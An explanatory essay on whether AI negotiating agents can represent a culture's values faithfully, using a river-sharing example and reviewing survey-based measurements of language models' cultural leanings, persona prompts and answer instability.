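# Can a language model represent a culture faithfully? Bias and value contamination in cross-cultural negotiation by AI

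## Language models as negotiators for cultures: the background

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Companies and individuals now use these programs to bargain, prepare for talks and draft agreements, and researchers have had them negotiate on behalf of whole cultures. To represent a culture, a model has to state what a group of people values and keep to those values under pressure, even though it has biases of its own.

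Suppose two communities share a river that no longer carries enough water in August. Upstream, extended families hold the land in common, elders allot the water by turns, and a household that has lost its harvest gets water first because its kin owe it that. Downstream, people own their plots, an elected board sets the rules, and most farmers think water should go to whoever paid for it. Each community describes its wishes to a language model, and the two models negotiate a schedule. Their draft gives every adult one tradable water right, creates a joint elected board, and sends disputes to a court. The draft might be sensible, but people upstream would still want to know where the idea that water belongs to individual adults came from, since none of them had said so.

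### The jobs a model may have

Each model on the river is a delegate, meaning that it negotiates for one party and can agree terms in that party's name. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three roles by who proposes and who decides. A delegate does both while the person watches. An adviser proposes and the person decides, which is how most people use a chatbot. A coach only comments on a proposal the person has already drafted. In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, over three games, with a different kind of help available in each. Forty-four per cent liked the adviser best and 19 per cent the delegate. Yet the groups' total gains rose significantly only when players could delegate, because people with an adviser or a coach kept changing or ignoring the model's suggestions. Every chip had a set value for each player, so the researchers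 could count that interference as a loss. The terms negotiated on the river have no set values, so the same kind of interference, such as an elder striking out the draft's line about one right per adult, could not be counted as a loss in this way.

AI agents already negotiate for companies. In 2022, Walmart adopted an automated platform from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that human buyers could not have handled one by one, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). Pactum's own figures, published in FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, are 2,000 suppliers at once and an average saving of 3 per cent. By July 2026, agents were closing supplier deals at scale while companies were still working out how much authority to give them, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't*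 (2026). A retailer's aims in such talks mostly concern prices and payment dates, and can be written down in full.

AI agents that negotiate for private individuals are still being tested. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let copies of its model Claude buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents then made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting the employees again. In December 2026, *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still placed an assistant that haggles with three car dealers "in the near future". The rules for such agents are also unfinished. According to a Financial Times report relayed in 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), Anthropic has asked law firms how a lawyer serves a client while still respecting a fair result, and has looked at having users sign a document that sets the agent's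 task and limits.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) provides a rare measurement of how well an AI agent knows the person it represents. Employees chatted with Claude for five minutes about their reading, then privately ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic reasonably calls this surprisingly good for so short a talk, and attributes the market's failings mostly to what the agents did not know about their owners rather than to how they traded. But each agent represented only one person's taste in books. A community's views on water are harder to collect, and its members do not agree with one another.

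AI is now used as an adviser in diplomacy. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, a special envoy of the Russian president, said that one can ask an AI what a diplomatic agreement would look like, and then how to make it reflect the Russian position more. *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (АПН, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear whether he meant a Russian model. Shortly before, he had described his conversations with Grok, an American model. If he meant Grok, a model trained abroad was suggesting wording for Russia's position, though a human could reject it.

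A mediator helps the parties reach agreement without acting for any one of them. In the river example, a single model would take input from both communities and draft terms, influencing the outcome mainly through its choice of words. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which models facilitate or mediate group discussions. Among professionals, the signs point to a more modest role, in which the model assists a human mediator. OKFN's *A Peace Negotiator’s Guide to AI* (2026) announces a course for human conflict mediators, and the AI Negotiation Forum, a network of practitioners, spent the autumn of 2026 surveying its field on how AI affects negotiators' tasks and judgement.

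A model can shift values even when it only translates, a job people use models for every day. If it renders "the water we look after" as "the water we own", it replaces care with ownership and changes the talks that follow. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with survey data, and they warn that a model can communicate in a language without representing the culture of its speakers.

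Last, a model may simulate people who are absent, such as herders away with their animals during the talks, or an entire culture. Most research on negotiation between cultures uses such simulations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, built models to represent eight countries and had them bargain in pairs over contested questions. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026), the debaters were a Western, an East Asian, an African, a Middle Eastern and a South Asian persona. The delegates now in commercial use act for companies and those in trials act for shoppers, while those that represent cultures exist in experiments, where the agreements bind nobody.

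### Training and persona instructions

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the program adjusts billions of internal numbers until it predicts well the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. In the process it picks up grammar, facts, and the opinions of whoever wrote the most. At this stage the model only continues a text. Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers, makes it respond to what a user asks. In preference training, people or other models compare alternative answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones, so the results depend on the judges' tastes. Taylor Sorensen, in a dissertation on aligning AI with diverse values, objects that most such work has treated human preferences as if they were all alike. These stages produce a model with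 default values, the ones it expresses when it has no role and no culture to speak for.

A persona instruction is text placed before the conversation that describes who the model should be. It leaves the model's internal numbers unchanged. A cultural persona instructs the model to answer or act as a member of a given culture, and can be one line ("You are a farmer from northern Thailand") or a page. The one that Zhang and colleagues print for the English-speaking West begins with "individual liberty as the foundation of society", then lists behaviour the culture accepts and rejects, and ends with its attitude to other worldviews, including collectivism. Whoever writes such a page decides what views the culture holds before the negotiation begins.

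Models follow these instructions unevenly. One employee in *Project Deal* asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and got one. Others asked for hard bargaining, but Anthropic found that this had no statistically significant effect on prices after accounting for those people's higher initial asking prices. The choice of model mattered more. An office market is very different from a clash of values, but a model might similarly adopt a culture's voice without changing the result of a negotiation. Models can also apply a simple fact about the user inconsistently. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) reports that a model may give the same British user the answer "Shakespeare" in English and "Cervantes" in Spanish.

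### Surveys and scales of values

To judge whether a model has misstated a culture's values, researchers need a record of those values. They usually use the World Values Survey (WVS), which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981. About every five years, its interviewers ask nationally representative samples roughly 250 questions on topics such as family, religion, politics and work. The survey has covered more than 120 societies.

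Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew the cultural map from a small part of this material. They took each country's average answers to ten questions and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scales behind many correlated answers. The first of the two resulting scales runs from traditional to secular values and covers the importance of God, national pride, abortion, respect for authority, and whether children should learn obedience or independence. The second runs from survival to self-expression and covers happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, homosexuality, and whether economic and physical security should come before having a say. Each country is a point on the map, and researchers can place a model there too by asking it the same questions.

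A point is a national average, though, and neither river community is a country. None of the ten questions mentions land or water. Zhang and colleagues also print the list incorrectly, including the question on trust twice and leaving out the one on respect for authority, which is the only item that bears directly on who should allot the river.

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, worked from a different base, surveys of IBM's staff in many countries. The scheme now has six dimensions:

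- power distance, or how far people with little power accept that others have more;
- individualism against collectivism;
- masculinity against femininity, Hofstede's labels for a stress on achievement and assertiveness as against care and quality of life;
- uncertainty avoidance, the degree to which people want strict rules against the unforeseen;
- long-term against short-term orientation;
- indulgence against restraint.

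The scores compare national averages. They are no guide to what a particular Dane or Iraqi thinks.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values applies to both individuals and societies. It arranges ten values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Adjacent values are compatible, and opposite values conflict. The circle contrasts openness to change with conservation (keeping things as they are), and self-enhancement with concern for others. Upstream, the queue for water is based on tradition and benevolence, while the argument downstream is more about achievement and self-direction. On Schwartz's theory, we would expect friction between these values.

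Many researchers report that models lean towards WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) values. Joseph Henrich and two fellow psychologists popularised the acronym in 2010 to criticise their discipline for drawing most of its experimental subjects from such societies and generalising to everyone else. The label is rough, since a devout farming family in Texas lives in a WEIRD country and may find a model's default values as foreign as the elders upstream do.

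### What "value contamination" means

The phrase "value contamination" comes from Zhang and colleagues, who use it in passing and do not define it. They write that earlier methods, in which several models debate and the outcome is decided by a judge model or a majority vote, "can amplify model bias or introduce value contamination". The concern is presumably that a judge model's own leanings affect its verdict, and that when copies of one model vote, most already lean the same way before the debate starts.

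This can happen in places other than judges and votes, so a wider sense is more useful. Value contamination occurs when what a model states or agrees to for a group includes values that come from the model, its instructions or another party rather than the group. The represented group is the community whose values or interests the model is supposed to state or defend. In the river example, the individual water right may have come from the upstream model's default values. It may equally have come from a consultant who wrote the upstream persona and thought individual rights were more modern, or from the downstream delegate, which kept repeating the idea until the upstream model adopted it. The draft would read the same in every case, but changing the model would help only if the right came from its default values.

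Making a concession is different from contaminating a community's values. If the elders would give up two days of August water in return for repairs to the canal, a delegate that makes the trade has served them, however well it suits the other side. Contamination occurs when the delegate declares that the elders regard water as a commodity. The imported value need not be a bad one. Women upstream may have no turn at the water in their own names, and some of them might welcome one right per adult. But a model that adds that clause has still credited the community with a decision its members did not make.

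Those women are also the reason to distinguish contamination from flattening, which is the loss of disagreement and variety within a group when a model portrays it. A delegate's statement that "our community wants the elders to allot the water" introduces no foreign values, because many people upstream do want that, but it leaves out those who don't.

Stereotyping is harder to separate from contamination. A stereotype is a fixed, exaggerated picture of people based on the group they belong to, for instance that villagers upstream defer to elders in everything, including marriage and voting. If the picture comes from outsiders' writing in the training data and the delegate bargains on it, that is also contamination. But the errors often run in different directions. A model's default values pull its portrayal of a group towards those values, while a stereotype can exaggerate how far the group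 differs from them.

Plain factual errors are the easiest to recognise. If a model gives the wrong number of irrigation days or the wrong month for a festival, anyone in the village could correct it. But a model could list every irrigation day correctly and still misrepresent the village's values, for example by proposing one tradable right for every adult. Rahman and Salam (2025), in *CCD-Bench*, distinguish between tests of a model's cultural knowledge, tests of whether it can predict people's values, and measurements of its bias along a single dimension. They argue that none of these examines what a model does when two legitimate sets of values collide, so they built a test that does.

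## What a faithful account of a culture would contain

A model can be faithful to a culture in one sense and not in another. Someone checking the upstream delegate could compare it with the village on four points: the average position, the spread of views around it, which views the same person tends to hold together, and how people conduct themselves in an exchange.

### Four tests of faithfulness

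The average is the easiest to check. Suppose 60 per cent of a village says yes to a question and the rest say no, but a model's 100 simulated villagers all say yes. The model gets the majority answer right but the mean and variance wrong. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the mean is 0.6 in the village and 1 in the model's version. The variance, a measure of how far answers lie from their mean, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the village and 0 in the model's version. This does no harm if the delegate only has to cast a single vote for the village. But if it has to tell the other side which terms villagers will keep to, it will miss the 40 per cent who object.

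A model can match a culture's mean answer and still miss how its members differ. On a scale from 1 (elders should decide) to 10 (an elected board should decide), half of a village might answer 2 and half 8. A model whose villagers all answer 5 would have the right mean but match no real villager's answer.

*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this in a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of true and false claims about Covid-19. One method, which showed the model a few real respondents' answers as examples, produced average ratings of 2.02 for the false claims and 3.13 for the true ones on a four-point scale, close to the real averages of 2.04 and 3.13. The researchers also scored how well each person told true claims from false. The method's distribution of these scores was 0.41 from the real one, where 0 is a perfect match,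 compared with 0.17 for a specially trained model whose averages were slightly worse. Improving the average may even reduce the spread of answers. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports a trade-off between cultural alignment and diversity in simulated World Values Survey respondents.

A model can also get the totals right on every question and still combine the views wrongly. Suppose that in the upstream village, 60 of every 100 people say elders should allot the water, and 60 say a household that has lost its harvest should go first. If people's answers to the two questions are unrelated, about 36 will say yes to both, 48 to only one, and 16 to neither. A model that portrays every villager as either traditional or modern would instead have 60 say yes to both and 40 to neither.

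| Should elders allot the water? | Should a lost harvest go first? | Real villagers | Model's villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 36 | 60 |
| Yes | No | 24 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 24 | 0 |
| No | No | 16 | 40 |

Both versions have 60 yeses and 40 noes on each question, so comparing totals would show no difference. Yet 48 real villagers hold a mixture of views that the model leaves out. An elected board that kept the rule about lost harvests would give 24 of them exactly what they want, but a negotiator relying on the model would conclude that it fully satisfies no one.

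People's opinions are rarely as consistent as a language model makes them. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people form their opinions issue by issue, and that mainly those who follow politics closely hold consistent sets of opinions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated respondents with real ones in three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among the simulated respondents as among the real ones. The highest figure came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, but it answered all the questions at once, which may have encouraged consistency. When the researchers adjusted the simulated answers to one survey so that the totals on each question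 matched the human totals, the correlations were still 1.54 times the human level for one model and 2.43 times for another.

Randomness breaks up these sets of opinions, but it can also make a simulated person's answers inconsistent. Bang and colleagues tried the usual remedies, such as making the model's output more random or giving each persona a life story. On one model, two answers from the same simulated person then agreed only 33 to 59 per cent as much as a real person's answers ten days apart. A simulated villager who supports the elders on Monday and the board on Thursday adds variety to the totals but doesn't represent anyone's view. All three surveys were American, and party loyalty there ties many opinions together, so the size of the effect may differ in a village without parties.

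Their study also suggests a sensible pass mark. Two samples of real people never match perfectly, so the researchers measured the difference between two such samples and used that as the standard. A stricter standard would require each simulated person to match a particular real one. The method with the nearly perfect averages in the Korean survey did badly on this, as its scores for individuals correlated with the real ones at only 0.27, where 1 would be perfect. A delegate would need that kind of accuracy to represent one family, but not to represent a whole village.

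How people bargain needs a separate check because surveys of values do not record it. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of text-chat disputes in which 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries played the buyer or the seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey. It draws on a theory about where people think a person's worth comes from. In "dignity" cultures, typically Western, worth is intrinsic, and people might shrug off an insult. In "honour" cultures, which the theory places mostly in the Middle East and South America, people must claim and defend their worth, and may respond with open anger. In "face" cultures, typically East Asian, worth depends on others and retaliation erodes it further, so people might show no emotion.

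A delegate could answer every question about God, elders and water as the village would, and still respond to an insult with a cheerful apology that the other side takes as an admission of fault. It could also get the manner right and the values wrong. However, the theory's predictions are averages over very large regions, and many people in an "honour" culture will shrug off an insult.

### Countries, cultures and variation within them

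All four comparisons assume a definite group to compare the model with. The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib (2002) objects to that assumption in *The Claims of Culture*, arguing that cultures are divided by conflicts over their own boundaries and that many theorists and activists wrongly treat them as clearly defined wholes. *Cultural Negotiations*, a paper on multiculturalism, quotes her dispute with Will Kymlicka, who had defended minority rights by appeal to "societal cultures". Benhabib accepts that there are British, French and Algerian nations organised as states, but finds "never a single culture, one coherent system of beliefs" behind them. If she is right, a model told to speak for Algerian culture has no single set of values to represent faithfully, and whatever it says will take a side in a disagreement among Algerians.

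Patten's *Rethinking Culture* (2011) explains the reasoning behind this kind of objection. No set of beliefs is held by all the members of a culture and by nobody else, because members disagree with each other and agree with outsiders. There is also a moral worry that protecting a culture defined by its beliefs can oppress the members who do not hold them. Upstream, those members would include any woman who wants a turn at the water in her own name.

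Survey research gives the objection a good deal of support. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) pooled 558 studies that used four of Hofstede's dimensions, with data from 32 countries and regions. Only 16 to 21 per cent of the variation in values lay between countries, and the rest lay within them. Occupation, sorted into just seven groups, accounted for about half the variation in power distance. They suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to a Shanghai lawyer's than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

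The often-quoted figure of 80 per cent for the share of variation within countries needs some care. It was calculated from the average scores of samples, which hide differences between people in the same sample, so the share is probably higher among individuals. Taras and colleagues report that Hofstede found country accounted for just 4.2 per cent of the variance in survey answers. But some of the variation among individuals is only careless or inconsistent answering. People in the pooled studies also averaged 29 years of age and 14 years of schooling, so the figures may not hold for herders. Several of the factors that explained more than country did in the analysis, such as economic freedom and corruption, are measured country by country, so nations are still part of the explanation.

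Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how far people in the same country share their priorities, using three datasets, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. Across countries, they found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most, which they take to refute strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for a shared culture. This exception matters in the river case because deference to elders is largely a matter of conformity. On other values, the two communities may often differ less than their delegates would suggest.

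Still, a small share of the variation can make a large difference in negotiations. Two villages of equal size might each split 60 to 40, one in favour of the elders and the other against them. The variance in opinion is 0.24 within each village and 0.25 across both together, so the difference between the villages accounts for 0.01 out of 0.25, or 4 per cent. That is about the share Hofstede attributed to country, yet the two villages would vote in opposite directions. A low percentage means that where a person lives is a poor guide to her opinion, but it doesn't mean that the villages will make similar decisions.

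Some researchers also defend the nation as a cultural unit. Inglehart and Welzel have argued that differences between countries are much larger than those within them, although they derived the scales of their map from national averages, which favours contrasts between nations. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites Akaliyski and colleagues, who argue that nations shape values more strongly than demographic differences or shared religions do. The paper compares ten commercial models' answers with those of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. Country explained about as much of the variation in respondents' agreement with the models as 15 social characteristics combined, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country and these characteristics together explained substantially more than either alone. The study measured agreement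 with the models, not the respondents' values themselves, but its results suggest that neither nationality nor occupation alone is an adequate basis for a persona.

Group knowledge also has practical uses. Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, give the example of an email making a counteroffer. How directly to disagree, and what counts as respectful persuasion, can differ sharply between Japanese, Iranian and Italian settings. They argue that a model that ignores these differences is still not neutral, because it falls back on its defaults. They want the model to treat group tendencies as context that doesn't determine how an individual will behave, say how uncertain it is, and invite correction.

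Researchers can also investigate how much a population agrees instead of assuming it. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) uses cultural consensus theory, a statistical method for detecting shared answers from the pattern of agreement among respondents. The study applies the method to ten countries, grouped by ethnic diversity as single-culture or multi-culture.

Patten's reply to Benhabib suits the river example well. He holds that people share a culture when the same institutions and practices formed them, such as families, schools and a language, whatever beliefs they came away with. A woman upstream who rejects the elders' authority belongs to the village as fully as they do, because she grew up under the same system of taking turns at the water. This definition identifies the members but not what they want, so a delegate would still have to find that out from them.

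### Concessions, persuasion and contamination

Even a delegate with an excellent account of its village has to make concessions. A concession does not change the record of what the villagers want. It is legitimate if they authorised it, get something in return and can later reverse it, though who may authorise it on their behalf is a hard question.

The jersey dispute suggests a way to tell a concession from contamination. Before the talks, Hale and colleagues had each participant divide 100 points among four issues: the refund, an apology, and each side's negative review. Participants then earned a bonus based on the points they won. Suppose the villagers upstream give 40 points to keeping the elders' turns, 30 to the rule about lost harvests, 20 to canal repairs and 10 to two days of August water. They already have everything except the repairs, so they start with 80 points. If their delegate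 trades the two days of water for the repairs, they end up with 90.

Suppose the delegate accepts tradable water rights and reports that the village cares most about secure individual ownership. The deal could look excellent when scored against those new priorities, so the check works only if someone records the villagers' points before the talks and the delegate cannot alter them. Even then, assigning points means treating everything as tradable. If the elders refuse to put a number on who owns the water, making them do so would already impose the downstream view of water.

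Reversibility also comes in degrees. A schedule for one season expires on its own, but a household that sells its water right may never get it back. Authority and a good price are weaker safeguards for the sale than for the schedule.

Persuasion is harder to classify. Suppose the downstream side points out that when turns go to the head of a household, a widow whose sons have left may lose hers. The elders argue about this with the rest of the village for a week, then give widows their own turn. This is not a concession, because the village received nothing in return. Nor is it contamination, although the idea came from the other party, because the villagers considered it and accepted it themselves. If the delegate alone had heard the argument and announced that the village now believed in turns for widows, that would have been contamination, even if the villagers would have agreed when asked.

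Patten argues that a culture's continuity depends on who controls the institutions that form the next generation. Kymlicka suggests that a culture may properly change through its members' choices, as Quebec's did in the 1950s and 1960s, and distinguishes this from change imposed by outsiders. Patten replies that members' choices are not always enough for a culture to continue. He gives the example of Misael, a skilled Machiguenga bowman in the Peruvian Amazon who moves his family to a town with a better school. Misael chooses to go, but his children grow up among another culture's teachers, language and employers, and Machiguenga culture is not passed on to them. In Quebec, values changed dramatically, but French-speaking Quebecers went on raising and teaching the next generation of French speakers.

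Something similar could happen less visibly in the upstream village. The elders might come to accept individual water rights after months of asking a model for advice, if it suggested such rights each time. A few months of advice is a much weaker influence than losing control of the schools, and it would be condescending to say that the villagers' change of mind doesn't count because software gave them the idea. There is more reason to doubt it if nobody in the village ever heard the opposite case. The delegate itself should take the argument about widows back to the village, and tell the downstream side that the villagers have not yet answered it.

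## How a model's cultural values are measured

Judging whether a delegate has pulled a village towards the delegate's own default values requires knowing those values first. Researchers usually ask the model the ten questions behind the cultural map and see which countries its answers place it near. Several later studies copy this procedure from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; final version published in *PNAS Nexus*, September 2024).

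### From ten answers to a point on the map

The prompt first describes who is answering ("You are an average human being responding to the following survey question"). It then gives the question, its scale and an instruction to reply with only a number. Small changes in wording can change the answer, so Tao and colleagues used ten versions of the description, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results. Some questions, such as those about national pride or signing petitions, ask about things a model doesn't have or hasn't done, so its answers can only describe the person it is playing.

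The researchers then standardise the answers, so that a ten-point scale and a choice between two options count equally. Suppose people in the survey rate the importance of God 7 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 3. A model that answers 4 gets a standardised score of (4 − 7) / 3 = −1.

Each question also has a weight for each axis, which reflects how closely the two are related. Tao and colleagues calculated the weights from 393,536 people's answers using principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. If the question about God has a weight of −0.3 on the axis from traditional to secular, the answer above moves the model 0.3 towards the secular end. If the ten weighted scores add up to 0.9 for self-expression and 0.63 for secular values, a fixed rescaling then matches them to the published map. The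 model's coordinates are 1.81 × 0.9 + 0.38, or about 2.0, for self-expression and 1.61 × 0.63 − 0.01, or about 1.0, for secular values.

Its distance from a country is the length of the straight line between the two points (the Euclidean distance). If country A lies at (1.4, 0.2), the gaps on the two axes are 0.6 and 0.8, and the distance is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0. Country B, at (−0.4, −0.8), is 3.0 away. The researchers then repeat the questions with a cultural persona, telling the model that it was born in the country and lives there, and check whether its point moves closer. The results might look like this:

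| Country | Survey position | Distance from the model's default | Model's position with the persona | Distance with the persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.0 | (0.2, −1.4) | 2.0 |
| B | (−0.4, −0.8) | 3.0 | (0.2, 0.0) | 1.0 |

The average distance falls from 2.0 to 1.5, which sounds like progress, but the persona has doubled the error for country A.

Reducing ten answers to two coordinates also loses information. A second model could rate God as very important and still be placed at (2.0, 1.0) if its answers on abortion and national pride were secular enough to compensate. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes Inglehart's statement that the two axes explain 71 per cent of the variation between societies. In Tao and colleagues' analysis of individual answers, the axes explain only 39 per cent, so the map describes countries better than it describes individuals.

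### Where the GPT models landed

Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with data for 112 countries and territories from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They excluded Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, leaving 107, because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. All five have Muslim majorities, so the benchmark has the most gaps in the region of the map where the models fit worst.

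When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o's answers were closest to those of Finland (a distance of 0.20) and Andorra (0.21), and furthest from those of Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). All five models leaned towards self-expression values. They varied more between secular and traditional values. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular and GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, with no trend from older to newer models. The prompts' language, the training text and the developers' own values are all possible causes, and the experiment could not separate them.

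Asking GPT-4o to answer as someone from a particular country reduced its average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought it closer to 71 per cent of countries. For Jordan the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it grew from 0.20 to 2.43, and for Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in longer and more complicated tasks, which would include bargaining.

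### Stability, extrapolation and steering

A model's position on the map is useful only if it depends more on the model than on the questionnaire. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this in *Randomness, Not Representation* with five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

They first tested stability, meaning whether a model's answers stay the same when only the presentation of a question changes. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys with data for 15 countries. They varied whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of the options can affect people's answers too, so some instability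 does not make models unlike people. But the claim that a model is closer to Germany than to Turkey is justified only if such changes move its answers by less than the difference between German and Turkish answers.

Khan and colleagues also looked for values in models' decisions. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting pairs, such as one individualist in tone and one collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. Requiring a reason before the rating had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term orientation (0.77) and almost none on power distance (0.015). Preferences on some dimensions also changed when the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues regard that change of role as trivial. This is debatable, because an employer and a coach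 may want different things from a letter, whereas it is less obvious why giving a reason should change a model's cultural values.

The result also depends on how the model picks its words. It can always take the most probable next word, which is close to what Tao and colleagues had it do, or choose at random among the probable ones, as chatbots usually do. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the WVS to four small models and calculated the mean squared difference between their answers and national averages. On this measure the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran 0.069. When a model from the French company Mistral reasoned before each answer, it was 0.022 from the United States if it chose its words at random, but 0.188 if it always took the most probable one. Depending on this setting, which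 most users never see, the same model was either about as close to Americans as other Westerners are or further from them than Iranians are. Even the closer match was partly misleading, because the correlations between the model's answers to different questions were unlike those in any of the populations he compared.

Extrapolation means inferring a culture's position on many issues from its position on a few, such as guessing how upstream villagers feel about strict rules from the fact that they put the group before the individual. Khan and colleagues tested this with Hofstede's questionnaire and 65 countries, with each of the five models answering for 13 of them. They grouped the countries by all six dimensions, then by every smaller selection of dimensions, and measured how well the groupings agreed. Agreement was close to chance with only a few dimensions and rose above 0.8 (1 is perfect)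 as they added more. Part of that rise is automatic, because a selection of five dimensions shares all but one with the full six.

Real survey data showed much the same pattern as the models' answers, so the problem lies less with the models than with the assumption that a culture's values on one topic predict its values on others. The same problem limits the cultural map, because a model that matches Jordanians' views on God and abortion may still be wrong about their views on water.

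Khan and colleagues tested steerability, which is whether a prompt can make a model answer as people in a given country do. They tried a written persona and then a prompt that software had optimised using half of the questions and their real answers. With the written persona, the average distance between models' and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between the answers of people in different countries, and with the optimised prompt it was 1.94 times. On these figures, Indonesians' answers would usually be a better guide to Nigerians' opinions than the answers of a model prompted to answer as a Nigerian. Some of the gap may come from scoring, because a national average can fall between two options and a model has to pick one.

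This result is compatible with Tao and colleagues' finding that naming a country usually helps. They compared the persona with the model's default, whereas Khan and colleagues compared it with real people from other countries. A Nigerian persona can bring a model closer to Nigerians and still leave it further from them than Indonesians are.

Khan and colleagues also showed that a small design choice can produce a dramatic result. Mazeika and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking using a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. This doesn't prove the model is impartial, because choosing the neutral option may be a habit from training. A delegate must also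 eventually accept or reject an offer, so the scale without a neutral option is closer to its task.

### Noise, tone and refusals

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) estimates how much of a particular model's answer to a particular question is noise, which none of the evidence above shows. It covers 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Nguyen and Ahmad asked the ten questions of the cultural map in 30 versions, combining ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They also ran one version ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices.

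For each pair of a model and a question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across the 30 versions) / spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. Suppose one model's answers about God have a spread of 0.5 across seeds and 0.9 across versions, while the 12 models' average answers have a spread of 1.0. The ratio is then (0.5 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.4. When the ratio is above 1, asking the question once cannot reliably distinguish the model from the group average.

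Of the 120 pairs, 117 produced a ratio, and 49 of these ratios (42 per cent) were above 1. The highest was 5.56, on abortion. GPT-4o was less steady than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, with ratios above 1 on six of the ten questions compared with two.

The "signal" here is the difference between models, not between countries. If all 12 models share a Western leaning, they will differ little from one another, and the ratio will be high even where they are all plainly far from Jordan. Adding the two kinds of noise also overstates the total. If they are independent, spreads of 0.3 and 0.4 combine to 0.5 rather than 0.7, and some of the 49 pairs might pass. Claude's noise, however, is understated, because its interface offers no seeds to vary and Nguyen and Ahmad had to record its random noise as zero.

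A position with a low ratio can still be wrong. Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model, gave the steadiest answers of any model, but they placed it at 3.96 on the secular axis, beyond the top of the published map. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore describe the ratio as a check of reliability (whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated), not validity (whether it measures the right thing).

Changing the tone of the instructions moved one Mistral model by 2.41 map units, about the distance between very different countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. On average, the combative tone moved models 0.51 towards the secular end. The experiment did not test whether angry messages from the other side in a negotiation would have the same effect.

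A model that refuses any of the ten questions can't be placed on the map, because the projection needs all ten answers. Llama3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions. AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, declined the one on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad left out these pairs of model and question, because treating a refusal as an answer that never varies would make the models look perfectly steady. Only as an illustration, they gave AceGPT the midpoint of the scale for its missing answer, which placed it near East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no country from the Middle East or North Africa close by.

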